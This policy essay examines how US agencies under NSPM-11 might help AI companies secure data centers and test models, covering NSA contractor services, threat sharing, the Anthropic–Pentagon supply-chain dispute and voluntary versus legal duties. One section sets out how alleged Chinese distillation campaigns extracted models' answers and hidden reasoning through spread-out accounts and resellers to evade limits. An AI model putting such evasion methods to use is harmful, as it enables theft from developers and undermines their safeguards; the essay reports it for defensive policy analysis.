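The defense industrial base includes more than 100,000 companies, according to the NSA. Any of them can ask for free help if it has an active War Department contract or subcontract, or access to the department's non-public information, as the NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* explains. A company emails the agency, shows that it qualifies and signs a short form. Setup sometimes takes less than 30 days. The company can choose any of four services:

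- **Protective DNS** checks the web addresses that the company's computers look up and blocks those known to be malicious.
- **Attack surface management** finds the company's machines that face the internet, looks for weaknesses and lists the most urgent repairs.
- **Threat intelligence collaboration** gives the company's analysts a secure channel for receiving non-public warnings and asking the NSA questions.
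- **Autonomous penetration testing** lets a small business use AI software to attack its own internal network, then repeat the attack after a repair.

The War Department pays for the program because contractors store its information on their networks. Companies don't have to report incidents to the NSA center that runs the program, though their contracts may require them to report them elsewhere.

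The results are hard to judge. In an undated article, the NSA says the DNS service handles 70 million lookups a day and has blocked billions of malicious ones. But one infected laptop can try the same address thousands of times, so the number of blocked lookups doesn't show how many break-ins the service prevented. The NSA also says its intelligence sharing has exposed and stopped state hackers' attempts among "hundreds of customers". If that means fewer than 1,000, the service reaches less than 1 percent of the defense industrial base. A better test would compare break-ins at enrolled contractors with those at similar contractors outside the program.

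#### Could an AI company join?

A developer that sells to the War Department already qualifies. A cloud provider that serves a contractor might also qualify, since an NSA official told ClearanceJobs that contractors' suppliers and service providers were eligible. An AI company with no defense business and no access to the department's non-public information does not meet the published conditions. In August 2026, two months after Trump signed NSPM-11, the NSA still described its AI Security Center as serving national security systems and the defense industrial base.

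Officials could write a separate agreement for such a company, because section 4(c) calls for support "similar to" what the contractors receive and doesn't require a contract. They might also give the company non-public defense information, such as a threat briefing, which would appear to satisfy the existing condition. Either way, the War Department would have to decide whether to spend money on a company that holds none of its secrets.

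The services would probably add less at a frontier developer than at a 20-person parts maker. A large AI company already has security staff and commercial filters, and the NSA designed its automated penetration tests for small businesses. The agency's private intelligence is harder to replace. If a company uses the DNS service, the NSA receives data about its lookups, which could reveal which suppliers, investors and research topics its staff are looking into. The DNS filter would not protect model weights on a network with no internet connection.

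### Threat intelligence

The government already shares intelligence about theft from AI companies, at least in public advisories. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of using large-scale distillation to copy American models. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

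The companies allegedly hid where their questions came from. They sent requests through cloud platforms and resellers as well as the developers' own services, and used gray-market middlemen called "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and tried to extract the models' hidden reasoning, ExecutiveGov reported.

One company may miss this. Suppose a rival wants 12 million answers in 60 days and spreads the work across 5,000 accounts. Each account asks 40 questions a day, about as many as a busy programmer might. If the accounts are split evenly among four developers' services, each developer sees only a quarter of the campaign. The agencies therefore want developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see. They also recommend looking for accounts whose use doesn't fit their subscriptions, and subtly altering answers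 to suspected copiers so that the answers make worse training data. Altering answers could harm an honest customer who is wrongly suspected and unknowingly relies on a bad answer.

The developers already knew some of this. OpenAI and Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax earlier in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The advisory added official backing and a view across several companies' models. It also grew out of a policy that predates NSPM-11. In April, the president's science and technology assistant, Michael Kratsios, announced plans to share information about distillation with AI companies, according to Security Management's *Distillation AI Systems*. The advisory therefore shows that agencies can do this work, but not that a partnership under section 4(c) exists.

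Even a data center at SL5, the highest security level, would not have stopped this copying, because the developers' own services sent the answers to paying customers.

Sharing government intelligence about break-ins would help secure data centers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study based partly on 17 interviews, describes how the exchange could work. An intelligence agency learns that hackers are sending fraudulent emails to AI companies. It writes a "tearline", a version of the warning without the secret sources, and a lead agency passes this to the companies. They search their networks for the same signs and report back, even if they find nothing. The lead agency then removes the companies' names and shares the combined results, and companies that found signs of the attack get more detail.

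The exchange depends on companies reporting what they find. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. OpenAI may have been right, but intelligence agencies might have had information about the attacker that it lacked.

One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too many technical details about threats that companies can find themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend on security. The number of agencies involved confused other interviewees. Mitch and colleagues recommend a single agency as the main contact for AI companies, whereas Trump gave the job to four officials.

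### Site design and suppliers

Security costs least to add at the design stage. Officials from the War or Energy Department could review a company's plans before construction and point out, for example, that a visitor entrance is too close to the servers or that the power supply needs filters. Section 4(c) lets them do this, but the company would not have to follow their advice. It is unclear whether any developer is getting such advice.

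A data center finished before officials review it may need expensive changes or never meet the higher security levels. The longer officials wait, the more data centers this could affect. IAPS found that operators' spending on physical assets rose by 40 percent between 2022 and 2024, with hundreds of billions of dollars a year planned.

A company can't solve the problem of supplier security alone. A developer could send the government a list of the firms that make its cooling controllers and network equipment, and an agency could check them against its intelligence. But a secret warning from the agency could be as unfair to a supplier as to a job applicant.

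A public rule would be fairer and would also protect companies that never ask for help. IAPS proposes that the Commerce Department work with the Defense and Homeland Security Departments to map which data-center parts come from China. Commerce could then discourage the use of those parts under its existing powers over foreign information technology. For data centers abroad, it could do so through export licenses for AI chips. But companies might pay more or wait longer for parts, especially if only Chinese firms make them in large numbers.

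### Attempted break-ins

Government testers can imitate a foreign intelligence service better than most private firms can. Some study classified reports on how Chinese and Russian hackers work, then use similar methods. They can also test for longer. CISA's testers once spent eight months on one civilian agency, while Mitch and colleagues found that private tests typically last two to three months. The longer test is more realistic because a state's hackers may wait months for an administrator to make a mistake.

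CISA and the NSA already test government networks, and the NSA can also assess defense contractors. A leaflet from DC3, the Defense Department's cyber crime center, lists "adversary emulation" among the services open to contractors. Section 4(c) would let the NSA offer similar testing to an AI company that agreed to it. The NSA and the company would have to be especially careful about who could read the test report, since a written account of how to steal a model's weights would help a thief.

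Eight-month tests also take up scarce experts' time. A team that tested one company at a time could cover only three in two years, so officials would have to choose which developers to test and how often. A developer's defenses could change a great deal between tests.

If government testers failed to break into a company's network, that would again be weak evidence that the network was secure. If they used a secret hacking tool, the company's security staff might record it and learn how it worked. The testers would therefore have reason to hold back their best tools, while a foreign intelligence service that badly wanted the model weights would not.

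### Joint research

Some defenses don't yet work at the size of a frontier data center. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 of RAND's recommended security measures with five existing sets of standards and guidance. They found that several important measures lacked detailed standards, including confidential computing, monitoring how programs interact with model weights, and vetting investors.

One proposal is for the government and companies to build and test prototypes together. These could include a tamper-resistant device that protects a whole set of model weights while a chip uses them, confidential computing across very large clusters, and hardware limits on outgoing data. The government could test these in its own computing centers, where a failed experiment would not interrupt a service with millions of customers. Agencies that study electronic eavesdropping could also test whether AI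 chips leak secrets through their radio signals.

The most likely funder is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for risky military research. IAPS proposes two new DARPA program managers, one for AI hardware security and one for supply chains, along with prizes and small-business grants. Section 4(c) covers only research that companies can't do alone. This limit is sensible because AI companies can afford to improve their own products, and public money does more good when every data center can use the results. A single company would have little reason to pay for a discovery that also protects its rivals.

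### Facilities built to government standards

The government also needs secure data centers for its own use of AI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers that could resist attacks by the most capable states. These standards were mainly for military and intelligence facilities, so the plan did not require private developers to meet them.

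Section 4(b) of Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 gives the president's science and technology assistant and the budget director 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to develop a roadmap for getting national security agencies enough computing power. The roadmap should include new AI computing facilities with "high security requirements" and an AI test range for national security uses. The range depends on funding from Congress, and the memorandum names no sum, site or opening date.

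The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents these facilities as places to run future AI systems at scale. The facilities could also help private developers indirectly. Builders would learn how to shield a very large computing hall, manufacturers would have a customer for secure equipment, and a test range could let joint red teams work without touching a company's live service. But a developer with no national security work might not get to use the range.

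The Energy Department could provide land for private data centers. In July 2025 it chose four sites for AI data centers that private companies would build and run: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Some of this land already has guards and controlled entrances. The department's laboratories also host company models on their own machines. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

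Such an installation protects only the copy of the weights at the laboratory. If the developer also keeps them in an ordinary data center, a thief will try there instead. Government ownership does not guarantee security either. IAPS notes that foreign hackers frequently get into even high-security government systems.

### Routes to a common standard

When government help is voluntary, each company still decides how secure its data centers should be. Officials who want a common minimum have four main ways to get one.

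| Route | Who would have to comply | What it would take | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Developers that sell to federal agencies | New purchasing rules | A developer can give up the sales |
| Conditions on federal land or funding | Companies that accept the land or money | Terms in a lease or grant | Other sites stay as they are |
| Critical-infrastructure designation | Operators that officials include | A decision on coverage, and rules for any duties | The label does not set a security level |
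| A new security law | Every developer above a threshold | An act of Congress | Slow to pass and costly to follow |

Contract terms would probably be the quickest route, because the government already sets security rules for its suppliers. Mitch and colleagues outline requirements that depend on how an agency uses a model. A model that handles Secret or Top Secret data would need the equivalent of SL5. SL5 is very unlikely to exist anywhere at present, so an agency that enforced the rule strictly would have no frontier model to buy, although Trump told agencies in NSPM-11 to adopt such models without delay.

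The terms would also have to cover the facilities where developers build their models. Agencies often use commercial models through government-approved cloud services. Mitch and colleagues point out that this lets developers serve federal customers without applying the full government controls to their development systems. A contract that protected only the cloud service could leave the original weights exposed.

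Conditions on federal land are narrower but easier to enforce. As landlord, the Energy Department could require a company to pass a security inspection before switching on its servers, and it could inspect the building more easily than a regulator with no legal right to enter. But if the terms were too strict, companies would build on private land.

Officials use the term "critical infrastructure" for systems whose failure would seriously harm the country, such as power and water. Designation can help a company get government warnings and advice, but it does not require the company to adopt any security measures. Electricity companies have binding security rules because Congress passed a separate law. It may be more useful to make sure that large AI data centers fall under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, as IAPS recommends. Companies would then have to tell the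 government about serious incidents, instead of deciding for themselves whether to report them, as OpenAI did with its 2023 breach.

A new law could cover every developer of high-risk models, including those that don't want federal business. Mitch and colleagues outline a version in which the strictest rules would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Developers of these models would face inspections and government break-in tests, and would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines for the worst failures would start at $10 million. Mitch and colleagues expect this approach to provide the most security and impose the greatest burden.

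### What earlier security rules achieved

Mitch and colleagues also studied security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, electricity, health records, payment cards and government contractors. They could not determine which rules produced the best security, because there is too little public data on how well the companies' defenses performed. They found more evidence on whether companies followed the rules.

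Companies have often failed to meet security requirements when nobody checked. The Defense Department used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019 auditors found that some contractors in a sample lacked basic protections such as multifactor login, and the department later began requiring many contractors to pass an outside assessment. Health regulators also relied on self-assessment at first, then found widespread failures once they started auditing. This is evidence against letting an AI company's own security chief certify its data center, as the draft SL5 standard would.

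Government can also make security standards mandatory, as Congress did for the electricity industry after the blackout of 2003. The industry had run a voluntary program for years, but some companies did not fully follow it. Auditors later found that the mandatory rules, which the industry wrote, still omitted some recommended cybersecurity practices.

Outside checks can also fail. Some of the scanners used to certify payment companies missed known weaknesses, and companies with serious security holes received certificates. In the chemical program, officials did not update their cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years, and their legal authority expired in 2023. AI security changes faster than chemical-plant security, so a ten-year-old rule for AI data centers would be nearly useless.

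Security rules burdened small firms most. Many defense suppliers with fewer than 50 employees said the rules were a serious barrier to government work, and small medical practices struggled to assess their own risks. Understaffed regulators also cause delays. The federal program that approves cloud services fell so far behind that some agencies used unapproved ones. There are far fewer frontier AI companies to inspect, so a regulator could spend much more time on each, but it would need inspectors who understood both AI and state hackers.

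### Who should pay

Developers may spend too little on security if left alone. Suppose a new protection costs $100 million a year and cuts the annual chance that someone steals a model's weights from 5 percent to 3 percent. A theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion. The protection would save the developer an average of $40 million a year, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. Counting everyone else's losses as well, the average saving is $200 million a year, twice the cost.

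The government could close that gap by paying the developer at least $60 million a year or by requiring the protection. A subsidy is easier to introduce, but it rewards companies for claiming they can't afford security, and officials would have trouble checking the claim. A requirement puts the cost on the developer and its customers, who also get most of the profit and use from the model. But it could drive out a smaller developer that can't spread $100 million across many sales.

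The companies should pay for ordinary security. Businesses that plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers can afford guards, locks and a properly isolated management network, and they need most of these to protect their own trade secrets. The government should pay for intelligence and shared research, because the same warning or discovery can protect many companies at little extra cost.

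It is less clear whether the government should pay for long break-in tests. More developers would volunteer if the tests were free, but a rich developer could reasonably pay for the testers' time. If an agency wants SL5 protection for its own secret work, the contract price should include the extra cost so that Congress can see it.

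## What makes companies willing to take part

Government help has a drawback for companies even when it is free, because the officials who provide it also learn a company's weaknesses. Under section 4(c) of NSPM-11, each company decides for itself whether to accept the help on those terms. That decision depends partly on how the government treats a company that cooperates on some things and refuses others. Since February 2026, the clearest evidence of that treatment has been Anthropic's case.

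### Gains and risks

A company that takes part can get intelligence about attackers that it couldn't buy, and testers who may find a flaw before a criminal does. It can also win business, such as the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million that the Pentagon gave Anthropic in July 2025. Government testing may reassure a cautious customer such as a bank, if the company can say something about the result. In Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, people at leading AI companies said they also wanted to get defensive tools to the people who protect networks, and to avoid "more draconian steps" by the government. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic later showed what such a step could look like.

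The most direct cost is delay. If a developer expects a new model to earn $5 million a day, a review that delays the launch by 30 days loses it $150 million. The loss is much smaller if the testers work while the developer's own engineers are still finishing the model. Trade secrets can also leak, since testers may learn how an unreleased model works months before competitors do. A company can also come to depend on one customer. Once it has built a special version of its model for the Pentagon and obtained security clearances for the staff who support it, it will find it hard to refuse the Pentagon's requests.

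The government's main gain is early knowledge of new models. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on its Mythos model before letting anyone outside the company use it. Officials could hardly have learned about it any other way. In his essay on NSPM-11 in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Nguyen, a former NSA official, describes the United States as a large customer for a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. Officials therefore have to rely on what companies choose to show them. A developer could submit the model it plans to sell without disclosing a stronger one it uses only for research.

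### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company's terms for military use allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI made possible.

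On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any business with the company. Yet on March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on contract language.

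More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had built the nuclear filter with Anthropic, told its teams to pause work that used the company's AI. It is unclear whether the pause affected the filter, but a dispute over weapons and surveillance had spread to an agency that worked with Anthropic on safety.

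The Pentagon argues that a commander should not need a company's permission in an emergency. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them for any exception to the two limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon could have addressed much of this concern by buying from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The designation went further by also limiting what contractors could use. Officials could answer that a contractor's product that contains Claude has the same restrictions.

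### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
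| Ruling in 2026 | August 27, for Anthropic | September 25, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | Officials had punished the company for its speech | The company could restrict what Claude does, whatever its motives |

In the first case, Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Her ruling did not remove the second designation, and on September 3 Michael said the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

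The appeals judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two judges in the majority held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The judges relied instead on the fact that the company trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

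Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at people who sabotage systems by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is able and willing to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the decision creates uncertainty for technology firms that want national security work. CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but its worry is reasonable.

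The ruling could also complicate red-teaming. Government testers often advise a developer to make its model refuse more requests, but the appeals judges counted past refusals of government tasks against Anthropic, even though the company had since resolved them. A developer that sells to the Pentagon now has reason to ask for written approval of any new safeguard that might affect military users.

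The decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still use it. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in November the government opposed the request, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

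Anthropic kept working with the government throughout. It gave officials access to Mythos in the spring, and the White House briefed the company on its testing framework in August. Each side had something the other needed, since Anthropic had one of the strongest hacking models and the agencies had networks to defend. But a smaller company would find a dispute with a customer harder to survive, and few startups could pay for two federal lawsuits.

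### The termination clause and its waivers

Trump signed NSPM-11 three months after the designation. In section 3(b), he told agency heads to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. One policy is that no company should be able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can end a contract for default, when the contractor has failed to meet its terms, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The clause also covers subcontractors.

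Experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* said the clause came out of the Anthropic dispute. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in federal purchasing, thought it was also a response to the government's dependence on single suppliers, and said its effect would depend on the wording of individual contracts. Nguyen notes that the policy settles who controls an installed system but not who decides what counts as a lawful use, the question that divided Amodei and Hegseth.

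Agency heads may grant waivers of up to one year when a relationship is necessary for national security. Trump's examples include "test and evaluation arrangements" and "threat intelligence sharing". These exceptions make sense because a company's model is just as capable and as attractive to thieves after its contract is canceled. The Pentagon can buy a different model for its own staff, but only Anthropic can give testers an unreleased Claude. A testing agreement that isn't a contract would presumably not need a waiver.

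However, the waivers are a poor basis for a long partnership. Trump did not say whether an agency could renew one, so a company planning a secure building that will take three years to finish would be unwise to rely on help that could end after a year. His examples also leave out vetting and data-center security, although officials could try to fit them under "other mission-critical applications". An agency head also has to report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

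### A small testing center close to the White House

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing center, has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That would cover 20 to 50 people at the $200,000 to $500,000 that frontier companies pay counterintelligence staff, with nothing left for computers. The center has also lacked steady leadership. Commerce hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the center as well.

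In August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The lack of reports affects companies too, because a developer gets less credibility from a test that outsiders can't read about. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

In October The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA, a Singapore news outlet. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials described informal reporting to the White House, which fits this plan.

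Direct access to Kratsios could give the testers the influence that supporters of the arrangement expect. If the testers find a dangerous flaw five days before a launch, going straight to him may get the company's attention faster than sending a memo up through Commerce.

Critics fear that political staff could soften a finding to please the industry, but staff could also exaggerate one to hurt a company they dislike. Anthropic would have good reason to worry about that, since a federal judge found that the administration had retaliated against it for its public statements. Other developers will be less candid with testers if they think a bad result could be used against them in an unrelated dispute. The White House could receive the center's findings without the power to edit them. If the testers kept a signed original and sent the company a copy, any later change would be easy to detect.

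### Who can afford to take part

In NSPM-11, Trump called for AI suppliers "large and small", but small ones will find it harder to join. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for a facility clearance, which may be longer than a startup's investors will wait. Without cleared staff, a startup may never learn what a classified test found.

Requests from several agencies add to the burden. A developer may get requests from CAISSI about a general evaluation, the NSA about hacking and an Energy Department laboratory about nuclear weapons. If it also sells to the Pentagon, the military will want its own tests. If each of these four teams needs two of the company's engineers for four weeks, the work takes 32 engineer-weeks. A company with 200 security engineers would barely notice, but for one with five, that is more than six weeks of the whole team's time. The agencies could agree on one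 test plan and share the results, though Trump's instruction to coordinate is too loose to make them do so.

Officials sometimes leave for the companies they dealt with. Frontier developers have hired former CIA and FBI staff, who know how agencies work and whom to call in a crisis. But a government tester who hopes for a job at OpenAI may go easy on its model, and one who takes that job will bring what he learned about Anthropic's. Federal law already bars officials from working on matters that affect a company they are negotiating a job with. CAISI could also require its testers to wait before joining a developer whose unreleased models they have seen, though that would make testers harder to hire.

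### A voluntary accord or a legal duty

Four days after losing in the appeals court, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will also check it, and an independent committee of the board will make sure the company fixes any problems.

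The accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them, and the administration hasn't said how it will check that companies keep their promises. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Trump has since set up a Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to recommend what the government should do, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

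The main argument for a legal duty to take part is that voluntary programs miss any company that declines. A careful developer may also lose sales to a rival that skips the tests and launches first. Federal car-safety officials can buy a car and crash it without asking the manufacturer, but an unreleased model exists only on computers its developer controls, so testers need either the developer's permission or a law that requires access.

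A law could also protect companies by limiting what officials may demand, who may see the results and what happens to a company that refuses. Anthropic had to go to two courts to learn what the government could do to it for refusing, and the courts gave different answers. Nguyen wants Congress to write the main parts of NSPM-11 into law and to fund independent evaluation.

Supporters of voluntary partnership can reply that engineers describe their mistakes more freely to an adviser than to an inspector who can fine them. Like a data-center security law, a testing law would also be slow to pass, soon out of date and hardest on small firms. If Congress required every frontier developer to submit its models to a center with a budget of $10 million a year, the testers would have to rush or keep companies waiting.

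The case for a legal duty to report is strongest for facts a company has reason to hide, such as a theft of model weights or a dangerous ability in a model it is about to release. Congress would have to pay for enough testers to make that duty worthwhile. Vetting advice, building reviews and joint research are better left voluntary, because they work only if a company is open about problems it hasn't solved yet.
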